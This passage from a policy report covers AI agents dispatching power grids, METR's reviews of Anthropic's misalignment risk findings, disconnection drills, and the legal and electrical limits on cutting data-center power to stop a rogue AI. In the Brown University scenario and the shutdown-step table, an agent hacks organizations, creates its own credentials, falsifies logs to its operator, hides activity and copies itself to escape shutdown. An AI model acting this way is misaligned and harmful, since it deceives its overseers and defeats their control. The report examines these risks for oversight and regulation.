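In October, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, provided one of the few outside checks of such evidence in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic's August 2026 report had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The company's previous rating was "very low", according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

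METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. The reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on trust in the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

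Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check whether the company's conclusions followed from its evidence, but not the evidence itself. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

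In November METR published work based on much greater access, including extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. More access produced a sharper finding, but it also left outsiders less able to check METR's reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

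Critics doubt that METR can act as a real check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a more basic problem, the lack of settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. On this view, even a fully independent auditor would have no agreed standard to apply, and developers should publish the evidence so that others can debate it.

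METR's work gives Calder a second opinion on whether the model is likely to misbehave deliberately, but it doesn't measure how well the model relieves an overloaded line. The reassurance may also be temporary, since a risk that is low because a model lacks certain abilities can rise with the next, more capable version.

### What a regulator should ask to see

Thapa and colleagues suggest judging an AI system in critical infrastructure on how quickly staff can contain a failure, how well people can understand its output, how it stands up to attack, how its operator manages supply-chain risk, and how ready that operator is to respond to an incident. A regulator could turn these criteria into a file that Calder must submit before its agent sends any live commands:

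- the definition of a failure, dated before the tests began;
- every test result, including abandoned runs, with the same cases run on Calder's conventional software;
- the agent's largest errors, and its results with lines out of service, bad data and tampered documents;
- the results of sending dangerous commands to the gateway;
- a timed drill, from the first unsafe command to confirmation that the plants no longer respond to the agent;
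- the exact model version, prompt and data sources tested, and any changes since;
- any outside review of the model, with a note of what the reviewers could see and what the developer could remove.

The regulator should read the agent's failures before its average score. If the file contains no failures, the tests may have been too easy.

The vendor can run the simulations and laboratory tests, since it knows the product best, but somebody else should choose the cases. In Trashchenkov's benchmark, the program that generates test cases is public, but the test operator keeps secret the seed, the starting number that determines the actual cases. A regulator could hold the seed, so that vendors could see how the program generates cases but couldn't prepare for particular ones.

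Only Calder can run the later stages, because they require its live data and staff. Calder may want the project to succeed, so the regulator should receive the raw logs as well as a summary. A government institute or an organization such as METR could examine the model, ideally with a written right to publish and a fee paid through the regulator instead of the developer.

Small utilities can't do all this testing alone. NERC's *New Technology Enablement and Field Testing* (2024) proposes a program called RETINA, in which NERC's six regional bodies would coordinate trials of new technologies, including generative AI. NERC's existing process requires an approved request to write or change a standard before a field test can start, so a utility has to identify the gap in the rules first. RETINA would let utilities run trials before identifying a gap. A rural cooperative could then see how an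 agent had failed in a shared trial elsewhere before deciding whether to buy it. The proposal is only a high-level concept, and each region could adopt it in its own way.

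## Disconnecting an AI system, and cutting power to data centres

Calder may have to remove its agent, perhaps because the agent misbehaves or the developer withdraws the model. Calder can disconnect the agent from its control systems and run the grid on conventional software. The model would keep running on the developer's servers. Officials who wanted to stop the model against its owner's wishes might have to cut the electricity to a data center, which is a separate task with different people in charge.

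### Taking the agent off the controls

Disconnecting the agent takes seconds. Calder's gateway stops accepting its commands, and the power plants' controls reject its account. Calder has to make both changes on equipment that neither the agent nor the vendor can alter. It should also cancel any other passwords or remote logins the agent could have used.

Disconnecting the agent stops new commands but leaves the plants at the output levels it last set. Suppose the agent has again confused the two plants, so that after 15 minutes the overloaded line carries 615 megawatts instead of 525. If each plant can change its output by 10 megawatts a minute, undoing the 150-megawatt shift takes another 15 minutes. Half an hour after the first bad command, the line is back at its original load and still overloaded. A license should therefore limit the total time to revert, from the first bad command until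 the fallback has the grid under control.

The fallback works best if it is already running. If Calder keeps its older dispatch software on in the background, with an up-to-date map of the network, dispatchers can switch to it at once. Starting from a saved plan is riskier. Suppose the agent has correctly lowered the western plant by 100 megawatts and raised the eastern plant by 100 since staff saved the plan. Reloading the plan would reverse both changes and add (100 × 0.4) + (100 × 0.2) = 60 megawatts to the line, raising its load from 495 megawatts to 555.

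Keeping the old software ready costs money, and a vendor may assume that Calder can retire it when estimating savings. If the dispatch software fails too, dispatchers can phone instructions to the plants while automatic generation control keeps supply and demand in balance. Phoning is slow, but it works as long as the dispatchers know which plants affect which lines.

### The trigger and the time to revert

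OpenAI's staff had an alert before the Hugging Face break-in but let the test continue, so Calder should write down in advance what will trigger a disconnection. The gateway could disconnect the agent automatically if the agent misses two replies in a row or if the gateway rejects three of its commands within an hour. The dispatcher on duty should also be able to disconnect it without asking anyone.

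A false alarm costs little when the fallback works. If the agent saves $2 million a year compared with conventional software, each hour without it costs about $228, and a full day costs about $5,500. Calder can therefore disconnect it on weak evidence and investigate afterward, but if Calder has let the fallback decay, every disconnection is risky.

NERC already requires something similar of grid companies. They must have a backup for their main control center, be able to switch to it within two hours, and test the switch every year. Two hours would be far too long to take to disconnect Calder's agent, which could send 24 more commands in that time. Montana's legislators considered requiring a return to human control within a reasonable time, but deleted that requirement.

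A few successful drills are weak evidence that Calder can revert reliably. If it reverts within its time limit in ten drills out of ten, its true success rate could still be as low as 74 percent, at 95 percent confidence. As with the simulated cases, it would need 59 successes in a row to show a rate above 95 percent. With five shift crews, one drill per crew each month would give 60 in a year. The drills should be unannounced, because a crew that knows when the agent will be disconnected will already have the right screens open.

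### Utilities that have run by hand

In December 2015, attackers took over control screens at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also disabled devices that linked the control rooms to substations, so staff couldn't close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power returned within about six hours, but two months later the companies still lacked some of their normal automation.

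In two smaller incidents, American water utilities switched the affected facilities to manual operation, and customers kept their water supply. Attackers took over a controller at a booster station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023, and a cyberattack hit the water treatment plant in Arkansas City, Kansas, in September 2024. A ransomware attack in May 2021 caused more disruption at the fuel company Colonial Pipeline, which shut down its main lines for several days but ran one smaller line manually for a limited period.

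These cases show that manual operation is possible when the equipment allows it and enough people know how, but not that Calder could run a whole transmission area that way for weeks. Ukraine's crews mostly had to close breakers, while Calder's dispatchers would have to keep working out which plants to adjust as demand changed. But losing an AI agent is usually a much smaller problem than losing SCADA. Calder would need a recovery like Ukraine's only if an attacker had used the agent to reach its other control systems.

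### Loss of manual skill

The best measurements of skill loss come from other professions. In a NASA-led study published in 2014, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator as researchers took away some of the automation. The pilots still controlled the aircraft fairly well by hand, but they had more trouble recognizing which instrument had failed and keeping track of their position without the map display.

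Dispatchers may lose their skills in the same order. After two years with the agent, a Calder dispatcher would still know how to lower a plant's output, but might no longer remember that the western plant affects the overloaded line twice as much as the eastern plant does. An annual test of whether staff can operate the screens would not detect this loss.

Skills can decline quickly. In a 2025 study at four Polish endoscopy centers, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before the centers introduced AI to 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop. Grid dispatch is also a different job, and nobody seems to have measured the same effect in control rooms.

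Calder can limit the loss by running without the agent one day a week. At $5,500 a day, this would cost about $285,000 a year, or a seventh of the agent's savings. It would also let Calder regularly compare the agent with the older software. The day should rotate so that every crew gets practice, and some sessions should use a simulator, because ice storms will rarely fall on a training day. A small water utility might need only a few days a year, since its tanks give staff more time to think.

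### What Brown University found about pulling the plug

Calder's switch protects Calder, but it doesn't stop a model that is attacking other organizations from a data center. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could swiftly and lawfully stop such a system by cutting its electricity.

The paper, from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, treats a power cut as the last of six steps:

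| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the model | The AI system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
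| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has been compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges | Officials miss one of many connections, or lack clear authority |
| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

In the paper's scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses an advanced model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a shared data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself and extracts payments that it labels consulting fees. The firm doesn't notice because the agent gives it false logs. The developer can't switch the agent off because the license covers what the firm may build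 and sell but gives the developer no control over the machines.

This case is deliberately moderate. In an emergency that threatened the whole country, officials might ignore the legal obstacles, but here they would probably have to go to court if the companies refused to act. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules for the power grid don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. An agent might copy itself elsewhere before a court ruled.

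Colgan and colleagues identify five ways in which an order to cut power could fail, including difficulty finding the hardware, backup power at the site, and uncertainty about which laws and institutions apply. The hardware is hard to find because running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so a dangerous agent could be in a smaller and less visible building than the one where its developer trained the model.

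Existing emergency powers are poorly suited to disconnecting a dangerous AI system. The Energy Secretary can order changes in how companies generate and deliver power, but Congress wrote that authority mainly to keep electricity flowing. According to POWER Magazine, PJM is working on a way to pay large customers that it directs to reduce their use, but the aim is to manage supply shortages. A court might read such a law broadly enough to cover a dangerous AI system, but a utility that disconnected a customer on that basis could expect a lawsuit.

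The finding matters only if the companies are unwilling or unable to cooperate. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models on the same day the government restricted foreign access to them, and no one had to cut the power. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting power also can't stop an agent that moves to new machines faster than officials can find it.

### The bill to let Homeland Security order a shutdown

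According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, a bill from a bipartisan group in Congress would give the Department of Homeland Security clear authority to order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". The sponsors cited the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill, introduced on July 23, 2026, had not become law by late October, when Colgan and colleagues found that officials still had no fast legal route to shutting down an AI system.

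Such a law would settle who gives the order. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on that question and neglecting how anyone would carry out the order. An official with full authority would still need to know which building to shut down, whom to call there at night, and how to stop the backup generators.

*Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Rosenfeld, 2026) calls for mechanical breakers with no internet connection that would trip automatically in an emergency and cut power to the internet, and so to AI. Officials and companies would no longer make the decision, so an AI agent couldn't keep the power on by persuading them. But a false alarm could shut down hospitals' computers along with the AI, and disconnecting many data centers at once would disturb the grid that supplies everyone else.

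### When data centers drop off the grid

At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia pulled loose, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made a joint overheat. The line's protection isolated the fault within about a twentieth of a second, as designed, but data centers in the area still switched to their backup supplies, removing about 3,800 megawatts of demand from the grid. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it the largest such transfer PJM has experienced.

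A short circuit makes the voltage dip briefly across the surrounding area. Data centers have equipment that detects these dips and switches to batteries and generators to protect the computers. The line's breakers also closed again automatically several times to test whether the fault had cleared. It hadn't, so each attempt caused another dip.

The first group of data centers to disconnect from the grid had been drawing 2,970 megawatts, according to PJM. Heavy demand lowers voltage, and utilities use devices called capacitor banks to raise it again. When the demand disappeared, the capacitors were still raising the voltage, so it went too high. That caused a second group, drawing 1,099 megawatts, to disconnect. Some capacitor banks then tripped, and control-room operators took further steps to lower the voltage.

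The frequency rose as well, but only to a peak of 60.092 hertz, because PJM shares its frequency with the whole eastern grid. On a grid the size of Texas's, the formula used earlier for lost generation gives an initial rise of almost 0.3 hertz per second for the same loss of demand. PJM told power plants to produce less and brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes, well under the 30 allowed. The data centers reconnected within half an hour.

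Nobody lost power as a result, though the head of a sensor company said customers had reported flickering lights and strange noises from their refrigerators (McLaughlin, 2026, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*). High voltage can also cause widespread blackouts. In April 2025, it caused power plants in Spain to disconnect one after another, and nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power.

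PJM had earlier transfers of about 1,500 megawatts in July 2024 and February 2025, so the size of the largest event has more than doubled in two years.

### What this means for a shutdown order

In the July event, the grid had to absorb the full, sudden loss of the data centers' demand, while the computers inside kept running on backup power. The same could happen if an official ordered a utility to cut power to data centers to stop an AI system.

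Backup power can also last much longer than half an hour. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, citing the state's environmental agency, reports that data centers ran on backup power for several days after a fire at a Loudoun County substation in the summer of 2025. A shutdown order therefore has to reach the people who control the generators on site, and perhaps the companies that deliver the fuel. If those people cooperate, they can switch off the right machines directly, and there is little reason to cut grid power.

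The electrical risk depends on how much load officials disconnect. PJM absorbed a sudden loss of 3,800 megawatts in July, so it could probably cope with losing one 1,000-megawatt campus if the local utility was ready to adjust the voltage. The data centers in Loudoun County can draw up to 4,248 megawatts, and those in neighboring Prince William County up to 2,186. Cutting off both clusters at full load would remove about 6,400 megawatts, far more than PJM lost in July.

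Grid operators could make a large cut safer for the grid by spreading it out. If they cut the power to a 1,000-megawatt campus by 100 megawatts every five minutes, power plants could easily adjust, but the last machines would shut down 45 minutes after the first. An AI agent that detected the reductions could use that time to copy itself. Officials would have to choose between a fast cut that strains the grid and a slow one that might not stop the agent, and they would choose better if they had agreed on a plan with the grid operator beforehand.

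A government also can't easily shut down a data center that utilities depend on. If Calder and 39 other operators run their agents from the same site, cutting its power stops all 40 agents at once. That is tolerable only if every operator can switch to its fallback, so the public has a stake in Calder's drills.

AI developers can also affect the grid through their data centres, even without permission to operate grid equipment. A company can change its demand by hundreds of megawatts when it starts or pauses a large training run. If an AI agent schedules that work, its mistakes can affect the grid by changing demand. A rule that only bars AI from controlling grid equipment would not cover this risk.

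### New federal standards for data centers

Until now, NERC's reliability standards have not applied to data centers. FERC began to change that on July 16, 2026, six days before the Virginia event. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gives NERC until December 31 to submit a first set of standards for "computational loads" and changes to its rules on which companies must register. NERC must also file a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027. NERC already planned to meet the December date, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary timeline offers.

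The draft rules cover sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. Their definition expressly includes buildings used to train and run AI. The owner of such a site and the company that operates it would both have to register with NERC and would owe duties to it directly. NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) lists three new standards:

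- CLO-001 covers connection to the grid, studies of the site's effects, and data for computer models of it.
- CLO-002 covers operating data and communication with grid companies.
- CLO-003 covers the coordination of protection equipment and the recording of disturbances.

The standards passed their final ballot in October 2026. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported at the time that they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. In November, NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals on these loads, according to Patel. *NERC Computational Load Standards*, a presentation from Texas RE, NERC's regional body in Texas, estimates that FERC will approve the first set in early 2027.

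This first set won't prevent another event like the one on July 22, because it contains no minimum requirement for ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief voltage or frequency disturbance. NERC expects to add one in 2027. A NERC working group has suggested using a recent Texas rule as the starting point, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*. PJM (2026) has already drafted its own voltage ride-through requirements, with the same thresholds of 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts.

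Grid operators also filed plans in November for connecting large customers. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM proposed studying new large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Other operators' plans covered flexible demand, customers that bring their own generating capacity, and clearer costs.

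All these rules concern the electrical behavior of a data center. A site could meet them all while its computers ran agents that command power plants in 20 states. The rules also apply to whoever owns or operates the site, so a developer that only rents computing space may have no duties under them. The agent in the Brown scenario could easily go unnoticed, because it might run in a building that draws less than 50 megawatts.

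The standards could still make a future shutdown law easier to carry out. Registration would give officials a list of the largest sites and the companies responsible for them, and CLO-002 covers communication between those companies and grid operators. Congress could also require those companies to name someone who can stop both the computers and the backup generators at any hour, and to rehearse the shutdown with the grid operator.
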